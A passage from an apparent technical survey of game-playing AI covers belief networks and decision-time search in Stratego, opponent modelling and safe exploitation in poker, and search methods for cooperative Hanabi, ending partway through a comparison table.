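Ataraxos also has a network that arranges its 40 pieces before the game and another that chooses moves. These two learn together through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from random play. Both the penalty and the size of the updates start large and shrink during training. When the researchers reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play lost the randomness it needed to keep learning and often became easy to exploit.

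The belief network comes last and learns from games between the finished networks. It identifies the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, row by row, and takes its earlier guesses into account. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the types of the hidden pieces and *I* is what the player has seen, the probability of a whole arrangement is

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid I) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}, I).$$

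The order matters for the same reason that card removal matters in poker. Each side has only one marshal, the highest-ranking piece. If two pieces are equally likely to be the marshal and no other piece can be, guessing each piece's identity independently would produce two marshals a quarter of the time and no marshal a quarter of the time.

The network's input includes the last 32 moves and a record of which pieces have threatened, fled from or declined to attack others. A piece that flees from a known captain may be weaker than a captain, or the opponent may be bluffing. The input also includes the probability of each piece type, calculated as if the opponent had arranged and moved the pieces at random, so the network only has to learn how the opponent's choices change these probabilities.

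The belief network is a transformer with 57.1 million parameters, about four times as many as the move network. Six encoder layers process the board and four decoder layers generate the pieces. Training took four days on four H100 GPUs and used every position in the self-play games. Dropout randomly switched off parts of the network during training to help it cope with people, who play very differently from Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues do not report how often the network identifies Stratego pieces correctly, so the evidence for its quality is how much it improves the search.

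### One move from start to finish

When it is Ataraxos's turn, it goes through these steps:

1. The belief network generates about 1,000/*n* arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, where *n* is the number of legal moves. With 20 legal moves, that makes 50 arrangements.
2. Ataraxos tries every legal move under every arrangement. The move network then plays the next 39 moves for both sides.
3. The move network estimates the result from each final position, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Ataraxos averages these estimates to get a value *q*(*a*) for each legal move *a*.
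4. It updates the move network's policy π for this decision only:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \left[e^{q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{\alpha}\,\pi(a)^{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

5. It draws its move at random from the new policy.

Here ρ is a reference policy that picks a piece at random and then one of its moves. The constants α = 0.002 and β = 0.02 set the penalties for moving away from ρ and from π. Suppose the only two legal moves, A and B, use different pieces. The network plays A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the search values them at 0.10 and 0.14. The difference of 0.04 equals two percentage points in win rate, counting draws as half a win, and it raises the probability of B from 40% to 81%.

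All the sampled positions contain Ataraxos's real pieces. In a poker search, this would be a mistake, because the simulated opponent would adapt to the player's real cards as if they were face up. In Ataraxos, the simulated opponent does not adapt during the search, and the move network chooses its moves using only what the opponent would have seen.

### Search as one more training step

*The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) gives the reasoning behind this kind of search. It calls a search method and a learning method update-equivalent if, from any starting policy, the search plays each action with the same probability as the learning method would after one more update. Any proof that the update improves the policy therefore also applies to the search, provided the search draws enough samples.

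The search can then devote all its computation to the decision the player faces, whereas subgame solving must divide it among all private hands consistent with the public information. In a game with no public information, subgame solving would have to solve the whole game.

The idea of policy improvement at decision time is older than the name. Monte Carlo search estimates the value of each action by playing out sample games, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In 1996, Tesauro and Galperin pointed out that this amounts to one step of policy iteration, a standard learning method. It works well in games without hidden information but can fail badly in poker.

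In Kuhn poker, a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet calls one time in three at equilibrium. Suppose that, because self-play was slightly imperfect, the first player holds the jack in 26% of these cases instead of 25%. Calling is then worth −0.96 chips and folding −1, so a search that takes the best action would always call. An opponent would then profit by betting only with the king.

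Mirror descent, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors without a magnet, changes the policy more gradually. With a step size of 1, it raises the calling rate only from 33.3% to 34.2%.

Sokota and colleagues prove that in a fully cooperative game, a small enough step of this kind at every decision never lowers the team's expected score. The proof requires a starting policy that gives every action some probability. The expected score changes smoothly with these probabilities, and a small step follows the slope uphill. Too large a step changes the policy so much that beliefs and values calculated from the old one become unreliable.

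There is no such theorem for two-player zero-sum games. For these, the researchers use magnetic mirror descent, as Ataraxos does, and their evidence that it is sound is experimental. In four small games, the corresponding learning methods approached an equilibrium when they gradually reduced the pull towards the reference policy.

They also tested the search in versions of Hex and noughts and crosses where players cannot see each other's moves. The starting policy was completely random, and the search used only ten sampled states per decision. They trained an opponent against each policy to estimate its exploitability on a scale from 0 to 100.

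| Policy | Hex | Noughts and crosses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random play | 74 | 78 |
| Random play with search | 50 | 50 |
| Network trained for 1 million steps | 34 | 37 |
| Network trained for 10 million steps | 20 | 15 |

One update at each decision made random play about a third less exploitable, but training a network with the same update rule worked much better.

### When the opponent plays differently

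The search samples beliefs as if the opponent had been playing Ataraxos's self-play policy, and simulates games as if both sides would continue to play it. It therefore estimates how good a move would be in self-play, whoever the real opponent is.

Suppose the opponent in Kuhn poker always bets the jack as well as the king. A second player who holds the queen and faces a bet should estimate the chance of a jack at 50% and always call, because calling is worth 0 on average and folding is worth −1. A belief network trained on equilibrium play would still estimate that chance at 25%, so the player would still fold two thirds of the time. The player misses a chance to profit, but at the equilibrium calling rate the opponent gains nothing by bluffing too much.

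Errors in the networks are more dangerous, because they can lead the search to choose actions whose value is overestimated. Sokota and colleagues measured this by changing one part of the Stratego search at a time. The table gives results in Elo, a rating system in which a 100-point lead normally means a score of 64%.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
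| No search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Full search | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| A fifth as many simulated games, each 10 moves long | 2169 | 2153–2186 |
| No pull towards the reference policy | 2174 | 2138–2215 |
| Beliefs based on random play | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| No penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

Without the penalty for departing from the network's policy, the program played far worse with search than without it. The researchers explain that the search exploited quirks of the move network that other opponents do not share. How far the search departs from the network's policy therefore matters more than how many samples it uses.

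The learned beliefs accounted for 70 of the 123 points gained from search, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors. Morenville and Piette had found that probabilities based on counting arrangements added little to a plain list of possible pieces. Beliefs based on random play are similar to such a count, so the 70 points measure what a program gains by also modelling how a player chooses setups and moves.

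### Results in Stratego

In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, lost one and drew four. If the games were independent and the players equally strong, Ataraxos would have had about a 0.03% chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 games that were not drawn.

The series lasted three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to prepare between games. He also knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of all 20 games, notes that another former world champion, Vincent de Boer, considered this a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos took about 1.3 seconds per move on one graphics processor, faster than people play.

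At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games and lost two. DeepNash had won 19 and lost nine at the 2023 championship, where Niemeijer was among the players who beat it. Sokota and colleagues argue that DeepNash's earlier record on Gravon came against much weaker opponents, because most players had already left the site. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

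Players found Ataraxos's pieces unusually hard to identify from the way they moved. Ataraxos arranged its pieces less predictably than people do. It avoided some common bluffs but used others that people consider too risky.

Ataraxos's final training run, including the belief network, cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million, based partly on a DeepNash developer's recollection of how long the training took. Ataraxos learned from 163 million self-play games, while DeepNash needed about 5.5 billion.

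### Barrage Stratego and dou dizhu

Results in Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces per side, suggest that Ataraxos gained more from self-play training than from its belief network. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) calls the belief network Ataraxos's key advantage, but that network was not ready when the Barrage matches began, so the first three series of 50 games tested the policy network alone.

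| Opponent (world ranking) | Search | Wins | Losses | Draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axel Hangg (4) | no | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot (3) | no | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | no | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The network won every series it played without search. With search, its score against Niemeijer rose from 55% to 67%, counting draws as half a win. This difference is only 1.3 standard errors, although Niemeijer had played 50 games against a very similar program before the second series.

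The evidence for search is stronger in dou dizhu, where a landlord plays against a team of two peasants. For this game, the belief network predicts which player holds each unseen card, starting with the highest. Each pair of programs played the same deals in both roles, with 10,000 deals for comparisons involving search and 100,000 for the others. The policy network alone beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by an average score of 0.152 ± 0.004 (standard error). Adding search raised this margin to 0.199 ± 0.015, and the version with search beat the version without it by 0.107 ± 0.012.

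Sokota and colleagues suggest that search is especially useful to the peasants, who have to cooperate without seeing each other's cards. But when only one side searched, the gain was 0.120 for the peasants and 0.095 for the landlord, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Training the policy further during play

Ataraxos imitates a single update, which limits how much it can gain from more computing time. Kubicek and colleagues instead continue training the policy network during the game, starting from sampled states of the current situation. The simplest version assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint, as unsafe subgame solving does. A safer version uses a gadget game, in which the opponent can take a fixed payoff instead of entering the subgame.

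Large games have too many hidden states for a program to write out the gadget game. Kubicek and colleagues replace the opponent's extra choice with a small temporary network that gives the probability of entering for whatever private information the opponent holds. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The belief network generates a hidden state.
2. The program plays from there to the end of the game with its current policy.
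3. It uses the result to estimate what entering is worth to the opponent. The blueprint's value network supplies the fixed payoff for stopping.
4. The temporary network raises the probability of the better choice.
5. The policy network learns from the game, with a weight equal to the probability that the opponent would have entered.

The belief network has to leave out the opponent's past choices because a gadget game makes no assumption about them. Self-play games reflect those choices, so the researchers divide each sample's weight by the probability that the opponent would have played that way. Suppose the opponent in Kuhn poker always bets with a king and bets with a jack one time in three. After a bet, self-play produces three kings for every jack. Giving each jack a weight of 3 and each king a weight of 1 makes the two cards count equally.

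The belief network generates the sequence of actions and chance events that led to a state, so the same design works for different games. The network also keeps training during play because each search changes the policy and therefore the beliefs that later searches need.

### The bound from a fixed reference policy

Kubicek and colleagues prove that a fixed reference policy limits the damage further training can do, even without a gadget game. Let ε be the exploitability of the reference policies, added up over both players, η the strength of the pull towards them, and *R* the largest payoff. If training reaches the equilibrium of the game with this pull, the total exploitability is at most

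$$\epsilon + R\,\sqrt{\frac{4\epsilon}{\eta}}.$$

A policy with zero exploitability therefore remains unexploitable. But the bound grows quickly for imperfect policies. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1, ε = 0.02 and η = 0.2 give a bound of 0.65, while the worst possible total is 2.

The bound applies only if the program retrains its policy for the whole game. If it retrains each subgame separately and combines the results, exploitability can exceed the bound. The proof also treats a player's strategy as a whole, whereas a network updates the probabilities at individual decisions.

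Tests on rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies showed why the reference has to stay fixed. When the reference moved with the policy, as in ordinary R-NaD training, the policy drifted towards a best response to the assumed opponent and became highly exploitable. A fixed reference kept the policy close to equilibrium.

### Exploitability and match results

The researchers then retrained the policy at every decision in Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel and Battleship on a 2 × 2 board. They used three blueprints for each game, from early, middle and late in training, and allowed up to ten seconds per decision. Every method made highly exploitable blueprints less exploitable, and the gadget game helped these most. However, the gadget game made the policy slightly more exploitable when it started from the strongest blueprints in Leduc and Goofspiel, even with more time. Its guarantee requires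 training to converge, and errors in the sampled beliefs and estimated payoffs add noise.

Nobody can calculate exploitability in the larger games, so the researchers tested the methods in matches against the blueprint. With further training during play, the program won more than 80% of its Battleship games. The comparison was fair in computing time because the opponent spent the same extra amount training its blueprint from the start of the game. After each game, the program restored its original network, because changes made for one situation could worsen its play in others.

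All the new methods outperformed single-update search, which brought only marginal gains in Battleship. This does not show that the new methods would improve Ataraxos, because the networks in these tests were much smaller, each decision took 10 or 30 seconds, and nobody has tried the methods in Stratego.

The version that assumed the opponent had followed the blueprint often did better in matches than the gadget game, though it was less safe. The gadget game gives less weight to games the opponent would probably not enter, which may slow learning.

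More time helped when the sampled states covered everything consistent with the public information, but seemed to hurt when they covered only what the player considered possible. A problem that Kubíček and colleagues describe in Battleships may explain the harm. If every training game contains the player's real ships, the simulated opponent can learn to fire as if it could see them, and it can learn this better the longer it trains.

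## Beliefs about how an opponent plays

Ataraxos and Pluribus infer hidden information by assuming that opponents play as the programs themselves would. If that assumption is wrong, so are the inferred probabilities. A player facing a stranger knows neither the opponent's cards nor their policy. The cards change with every deal, but the policy may stay the same for a whole match, so the player can gather evidence about it from hand to hand.

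### Opponent types

In 1967, the economist John Harsanyi introduced the standard way of representing what players do not know about each other. Each player has a type, which represents their private characteristics. Types are drawn at random before play begins, and each player learns only their own. Garrido-Merchán points out that reinforcement learning uses the same construction when a decision problem has an unknown parameter. In poker, an opponent's type is usually the policy they follow. Programs for the negotiation game Diplomacy also use types.

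Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of types in the same way as those of cards. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker has checked with the queen, and the second player is one of two types. A balanced opponent bets one jack in three, as in equilibrium, while a constant bluffer bets every jack. Both always bet the king. If the two types are equally likely at first, one hand changes the odds as follows:

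| What the first player sees | Probability if balanced | Probability if a constant bluffer | New probability of a constant bluffer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A check, then a jack | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| A bet, then a jack after a call | 1/6 | 1/2 | 75% |
| A bet, then a king after a call | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| A bet, then nothing after a fold | 2/3 | 1 | 60% |

Suppose the first player calls, sees a jack, and in a later hand faces another bet while holding the queen. The expected bluffing rate is now 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 5/6, so the opponent holds the jack with probability (5/6)/(1 + 5/6), or about 45%. Calling loses 0.18 chips on average, while folding loses 1.

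Averaging the two policies gives the right answer here. More generally, the expected payoff against a distribution over policies equals the payoff against their mean, and *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) bases its method on this fact.

Calling was already the better choice before the jack appeared, when it was worth −0.4. Against the balanced type, calling and folding are equally good, so any chance that the opponent is a constant bluffer favours calling. But these two types leave out opponents who bluff less than the equilibrium rate, and an opponent who has bluffed once may stop. For a first player who never opens with a bet, the table compares the average result, in chips per hand, of always calling with the queen and of the equilibrium policy.

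| First player's policy with the queen | Against a constant bluffer | Against a balanced opponent | Against one who never bluffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call one time in three | −1/18 | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| Always call | +1/6 | −1/18 | −1/6 |

### Beliefs about beliefs

If the opponent is also learning, their policy depends on what they believe about the first player's policy, which depends on what the first player believes about theirs, and so on indefinitely.

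Interactive POMDPs, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, stop this regress at a fixed depth. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of one decision-maker who cannot see the full state of the world. The interactive version adds the other player's possible beliefs and ways of reasoning to the hidden state. A level-0 player does not model anyone, a level-1 player holds beliefs about level-0 players, and a player at any higher level holds beliefs about players at the levels below.

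In Kuhn poker, suppose a level-0 second player bets at random. A level-1 first player should then always call with the queen, a level-2 second player should never bluff, a level-3 first player should always fold the queen, and a level-4 second player should always bluff. The recommended play therefore depends on the level at which the modeller stops, and the computation grows with every level. In an equilibrium, each policy is a best response to the other, so the modeller doesn't have to choose a level.

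### Bayes' Bluff

In *Bayes' Bluff*, Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2005) applied Bayesian updating to whole poker policies, assuming that the opponent's policy stays fixed during a match. For Leduc hold'em, they used a Dirichlet prior, which acts as if each action had already been seen a few times at each information set. Exact updating took too much computation, so their program drew 1,000 policies from the prior before each match and updated the probabilities of only those policies.

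They compared three ways of using the result. Bayesian best response plays the best response to the whole weighted set of policies, a second method responds only to the most likely policy, and Thompson's response draws one policy at random according to the probabilities and plays the best response to it. In matches of 200 hands against opponents drawn from the same prior, all three won more than Vexbot, an earlier program that relied on observed frequencies. The researchers acknowledge that this test favoured their methods because the prior was correct.

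The three methods performed almost identically because one sampled policy usually dominated the rest within 20 hands. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, shows that the dominant policy can be wrong however long the match lasts. Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, and the program has sampled three policies:

| Sampled policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the probabilities |
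| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.032 |
| B | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.018 |
| C | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.030 |

The average of the three policies is exactly the opponent's policy. But the likelihood of a long match depends on the product in the last column, so the probability the program assigns to policy A approaches 1.

Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible policies for the most probable one. This search is a convex optimisation problem and can be solved efficiently. He tested the method in Kuhn poker against 100 random opponents for 3,000 hands each. By the end it earned 0.573 chips per hand, compared with 0.557 for Bayesian best response with ten samples and 0.576 for a perfect best response. The equilibrium policy best suited to each opponent earned only 0.173. Random opponents make large mistakes, so this gap is weak evidence about play against competent ones.

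In full limit hold'em, a program almost never sees the same information set twice, so Southey and colleagues needed a prior that links similar situations. A poker expert described each policy with ten numbers. Five covered habits such as bluffing and slow play, and five described how the opponent expects the program to play, which is one step of the regress. With this prior, Thompson's response did about as well as Vexbot over 200 hands.

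### What folded hands hide

Players see each other's cards only at a showdown. When a hand ends in a fold, the program has to add up the probabilities of the observed betting over every hand the opponent could have held, and the result may not help it tell very different policies apart. Suppose the first player always folds the queen to a bet. A balanced opponent and one who bets every jack but only a third of their kings both bet two thirds of the time against a queen, so a hand that ends with a bet and a fold is equally likely against either. The program can distinguish them only from hands in which the opponent checks and both players show their cards.

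The hands that reach a showdown are not a fair sample either. If the first player calls only with the king, every bet they call turns out to be a bluff, because the opponent cannot hold the king and never bets the queen. A player who counted only revealed cards would conclude that every bet is a bluff, although a balanced opponent who bets when the first player holds the queen has the jack only 25% of the time.

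Errors of this kind can also sustain themselves. Southey and colleagues found that Vexbot could come to believe that its opponent always had a winning hand, and then fold so often that it never saw the cards that would have corrected the mistake. Ganzfried's method has a related limit. Its proof of convergence requires play to keep reaching every decision the program is learning about, and the program's own policy can prevent this.

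### Restricted Nash responses

A best response to a mistaken model can lose heavily. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured this in limit hold'em. They built models of seven programs from up to five million hands each, computed a best response to each model, and played each response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium one. The table gives results in mbb/game for responses to A60, the weakest of the seven.

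| Policy | Against A60 | Average against all eight programs | Worst result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | +78 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium policy | +93 | +56 | 0 |

A restricted Nash response is the solution of a modified game. With probability *p*, the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand; otherwise, the opponent plays freely. The player does not know which applies. Setting *p* to 0 gives an equilibrium, and setting it to 1 gives a best response to the model. For the table, Johanson and colleagues chose *p* so that the response's exploitability in their abstraction was about 100 mbb/game.

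No policy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the response does. To prove this, let ε be the response's exploitability and *v* the value of the game. In hands where the opponent is free to choose its policy, it plays the one that is worst for the response, so the response earns *v* − ε. Any other policy with exploitability of at most ε earns at least *v* − ε in those hands. If it also earned more against the model, it would earn more than the response in the modified game overall, which is impossible because the response is already the best reply in that game.

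In Kuhn poker, the model could be the constant bluffer. If *p* is below 1/3, a free opponent can bluff rarely enough to bring the overall rate down to the equilibrium rate, so the response is an equilibrium policy. If *p* is above 1/3, the opponent bluffs too often overall even if they never choose to bluff, so the response is always to call with the queen.

Larger games have many such decisions, which change at different values of *p*. A graph of winnings against the modelled opponent, with exploitability on the horizontal axis, rises steeply and then flattens. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) found that against a Leduc opponent who calls far too often, *p* = 0.5 captured 46% of the possible gain with only 6% of the best response's exploitability. A small risk can therefore bring much of the benefit, although it brought almost none against a nearly sound opponent.

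In 2025, Milec and colleagues studied how to compute counter-strategies with depth-limited search, which avoids solving the whole game. For a restricted Nash response, the opponent's range at the depth limit must combine the hands that an opponent following the model would hold there with those that a free opponent would hold.

### Data biased responses

The theorem about restricted Nash responses assumes the model is correct. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) tested what happens when the model is built from limited data. Their opponent was an overly aggressive program that could lose at most 28 mbb/game within their abstraction. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising *p* made the response both more exploitable and less profitable. A million hands of the opponent playing against itself were no use either, because the model's predictions were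 only guesses in situations that self-play never reached.

Their solution was to give each information set *I* its own probability of following the model, based on the number of observations *n* there. One version uses

$$p(I) = p_{\max}\,\frac{n(I)}{s + n(I)},$$

where *s* controls how quickly confidence grows. With no observations, the opponent is free to play the worst case. If *s* = 1 and *p*ₘₐₓ = 1, one observation gives the model a weight of 50% and nine give it 90%. Johanson and Bowling proved that with *p*ₘₐₓ = 1, this is the best policy for a player who wants to do well under every Dirichlet prior worth at most *s* imaginary observations.

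With 100 or 1,000 observed hands, the new responses gained very little but became only slightly more exploitable, provided *p*ₘₐₓ was below 1. They remained useful when the data came from self-play. But every observation in these experiments showed both players' cards, and a real opponent who folds would not reveal theirs.

### Risking only past winnings

In *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), Ganzfried and Sandholm let a player risk only the expected winnings gained from the opponent's mistakes. The player starts with an allowance of zero, which grows when the opponent makes a mistake that costs them money on average. Before each hand, the player may choose any policy whose exploitability does not exceed the allowance, so the player's expected result over the match never falls below the value of the game. The allowance must count expected winnings rather than chips actually won, because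 the player can win chips through luck when the opponent has made no mistake.

This rule can be very restrictive. In Kuhn poker, a constant bluffer never adds to the allowance, because an equilibrium policy earns the same −1/18 however often the opponent bluffs, so the player can never start calling more often. An opponent who calls a bet with the jack does add to the allowance, since that call cannot win.

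The rule also requires an exact equilibrium, which nobody has for no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, replace the value of the game with the worst-case result of the program's own approximate policy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly requires only that adapting not increase the exploitability a program already has.

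Li and Huang set a fixed limit on exploitability and check every policy against it before use. Their program looks for opponent actions whose frequency differs from equilibrium by more than ten percentage points, after allowing for chance. It models the opponent using the smallest deviation from equilibrium that fits the data, computes a restricted response, and then calculates exactly how much a worst-case opponent could win against that response. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but cannot raise its exploitability above the limit.

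The method played 800-hand matches against 24 scripted Leduc opponents, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. By the end, it was earning 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play, out of a possible 1.169. A player that chose at random before each hand between an equilibrium policy and a best response to the same model earned 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04.

This safety slows learning. Against 12 opponents that made many small errors instead of one or two large ones, the program had found something to exploit in only one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000. The check takes about three milliseconds in Leduc, but nobody can compute exploitability exactly in no-limit hold'em.

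### Learned opponent models

In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a transformer to model and exploit opponents at the same time. Its input includes how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in different situations. It first learns to predict the opponent's actions while playing an equilibrium policy, then learns to imitate best responses. Training keeps it closer to equilibrium against opponents who make few mistakes.

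Against 12 new Leduc opponents, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play did. Almost two thirds of this gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, and the average gain over the other 11 was 0.041. StratFormer did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play against an opponent who called slightly too often, probably because it bluffed too much, and 0.050 worse against an equilibrium opponent. A small loss to one sound opponent, which Caen and colleagues describe as near-equilibrium safety, does not rule out a large loss to one who targets the program's weaknesses.

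*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a program may move from a fixed policy over a whole session. Each change uses part of a budget, measured by KL divergence. The program estimates the immediate risk of a change and the value of saving the budget for later. If the opponent's recent actions differ sharply from their earlier ones, the program returns to the fixed policy. When session results lie between −*U* and *U*, a total budget of *B* can change the expected result by at most *U*√(2*B*). A budget of 0.02 therefore allows a change of up to a fifth of *U*, so the guarantee is loose unless the budget is very small.

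Hu and colleagues compared several methods in Leduc. Gains and losses are relative to their near-equilibrium policy, and the last column shows how long each method took to become profitable again after the opponent changed policy.

| Method | Gain against weak opponents | Result against worst opponent | Exploitability | Hands to recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best response to the model | +0.110 | −0.185 | 0.156 | 45 |
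| Restricted Nash response | +0.041 | −0.042 | 0.058 | 28 |
| Data biased response | +0.049 | −0.054 | 0.064 | 27 |
| StratFormer | +0.066 | −0.045 | 0.052 | 18 |
| SafeAdapt-Poker | +0.072 | −0.013 | 0.026 | 9 |

Removing the budget raised SafeAdapt-Poker's gain to 0.104 but increased its loss against the worst opponent to 0.092. When the best opportunities came late in a session, the program had saved enough budget for 78% of them, compared with 63% for a version that did not plan for later opportunities. These are the designers' own tests in a six-card game, so the versions may not rank the same way in hold'em.

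### Opponents who conceal their type

An opponent can mislead by choosing what evidence to give about how it plays. In Kuhn poker, a called bluff with the jack costs the second player one chip more than checking would have. But if the first player responds by calling with every queen, the second player can stop bluffing and gain 1/9 of a chip per hand, which recovers the lost chip in nine hands on average.

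Li and Huang tested a similar trap, in which the opponent played badly at first and then switched to a best response. Their program lost 0.009 chips per hand with a limit on its exploitability and 1.25 without one.

*Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) models concealment as part of the game. An attacker crosses a grid towards a target, and a defender watches the first part of the route before placing a barrier. The attacker's type is a private map that shows some areas in less detail, and the attacker must use the same action probabilities everywhere within each coarse region. A defender who knew the map could put the barrier where the attacker cannot steer around it precisely.

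Guan and colleagues solve for an equilibrium in which the attacker commits to a policy for each type and the defender responds using Bayes' rule. In simulations, the attacker randomised its route and often led the defender to choose the less effective barrier. The attacker conceals its type only when this improves its result, so it does not always try to maximise the defender's uncertainty. The defender's inference accounts for the attacker's incentive to mislead, unlike a model that assumes a fixed opponent.

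### Equilibrium or exploitation?

Equilibrium play needs no data about the opponent and cannot be misled by false evidence, but the winnings it forgoes depend on the opponent. The near-equilibrium program in Johanson and colleagues' tests won 93 mbb/game from A60, less than a twentieth of what the best response won. Some competitions reward winning heavily from weak opponents. Johanson and Bowling report that in two successive years, the winner of the total-winnings event at the annual computer poker competition had lost to some opponents but won the most from the weakest.

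There is much less to gain from strong opponents. Li and Huang also tested their program in Liar's Dice against 12 policies from runs of Monte Carlo CFR. It earned only 0.0065 chips per hand more than equilibrium play, although a perfect best response would have earned between 0.03 and 0.48. In Leduc, 800 hands were rarely enough to confirm a pattern of small errors, and DeepStack's human opponents were each asked to play 3,000 hands of a vastly larger game. Equilibrium play is therefore the better choice for a short match against a strong, unfamiliar opponent. Exploitation makes more sense against opponents with large, persistent weaknesses, especially if the program has records of their play and a limit on what it can lose if they change how they play.

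## Beliefs in cooperative, hidden-role and negotiation games

Poker players try not to reveal their cards through their bets. Players in a cooperative game share one score, so they want their partners to interpret their actions correctly. A program for such a game has to infer hidden cards from its partner's actions, as in poker, and also choose actions that its partner can interpret.

The usual test is Hanabi, which has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so only the partner can see them. The players try to build each colour in order from 1 to 5 and score a point per card, for a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or rank in the partner's hand. Discarding a card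 recovers a token, and three wrong plays end the game.

### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built on the idea of a coordinator who sees only the shared information and gives each player a prescription. A turn in their program, BAD, goes as follows:

1. A neural network takes the public information and a public belief about both hands. For every hand the acting player might see, it gives the probability of each action.
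2. A random seed that both players share turns these probabilities into a deterministic rule, with one action for each possible hand.
3. The acting player looks at the partner's cards and takes the action that the rule prescribes.
4. Both players rule out the hands for which the rule prescribes a different action.

The shared seed helps the program learn to communicate. The program has to try random actions to discover good signals, but the partner learns nothing about the cards from an action chosen without regard to them. BAD therefore randomly picks a whole rule for choosing actions based on the cards a player sees, then follows it exactly. The partner knows the rule from the shared seed and can still interpret the action.

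Suppose that, at the start of a game, a hint marks one of a player's older cards as red. Taken literally, the hint implies only that the newest card is not red. Of the 40 cards in other colours, 12 are 1s, so the chance that the newest card is playable stays at 30%. But if the announced rule was to hint red only when the newest card is playable, the newest card is certain to be playable.

BAD learned a convention much like this one. Players who received a red or yellow hint then played their newest card in over 80% of cases. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information BAD's players had about their hands came from conventions, and the rest from literal hints and counting cards.

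BAD cannot store the full public belief because there are 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands at the start. Instead, it keeps separate probabilities for each card and estimates the updates from thousands of sampled hands. Treating the cards as independent can produce impossible beliefs, so the program repeatedly adjusts each card's probabilities to allow for the others. BAD averaged 24.17 points, compared with 23.92 for a recurrent network. The network's belief input reflected only hints and card counts, so it had to learn what the partner's choices implied.

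### SPARTA's search over exact beliefs

*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents SPARTA, a method that adds search during play to a policy the players agree on in advance. In the simpler version, only one player searches. That player tracks the exact probability of each hand they could hold, and updates these probabilities by working out what their partner would have done on seeing each hand. SPARTA then samples hands from this belief, plays out the rest of the game under the agreed policy after each possible action, and compares the average scores.

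In poker, a program that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may be exploitable, but a partner in Hanabi has no reason to exploit it. Lerer and colleagues prove that SPARTA cannot lower the team's expected score, apart from an error that shrinks as more games are simulated.

This guarantee fails if both players search while each assumes the other follows the agreed policy, because their beliefs are then wrong. In the second version of SPARTA, each player therefore repeats the partner's search, using the same random seed, for every hand the partner might have been looking at. Early in the game this could require nearly 10 million searches. Later hints rule out many of these hands, so the players postpone the repetition until the number that remain falls below a limit. With a limit of 10,000, a player can search on 86% of turns. SPARTA raised the best two-player score from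 24.08 to 24.61.

### Learned belief search

Computing an exact belief takes a lot of time and memory. *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exact belief with a network that predicts a player's own cards one at a time, from oldest to newest. The search also stops each simulated game after 16 moves and estimates the remaining points.

The two methods were compared on versions of Hanabi with different hand sizes. The seven-card version had four hint tokens instead of eight to make it harder. Times are averages per game, measured on five processor cores and one graphics card.

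| Cards per hand | Policy alone | SPARTA | Learned belief search |
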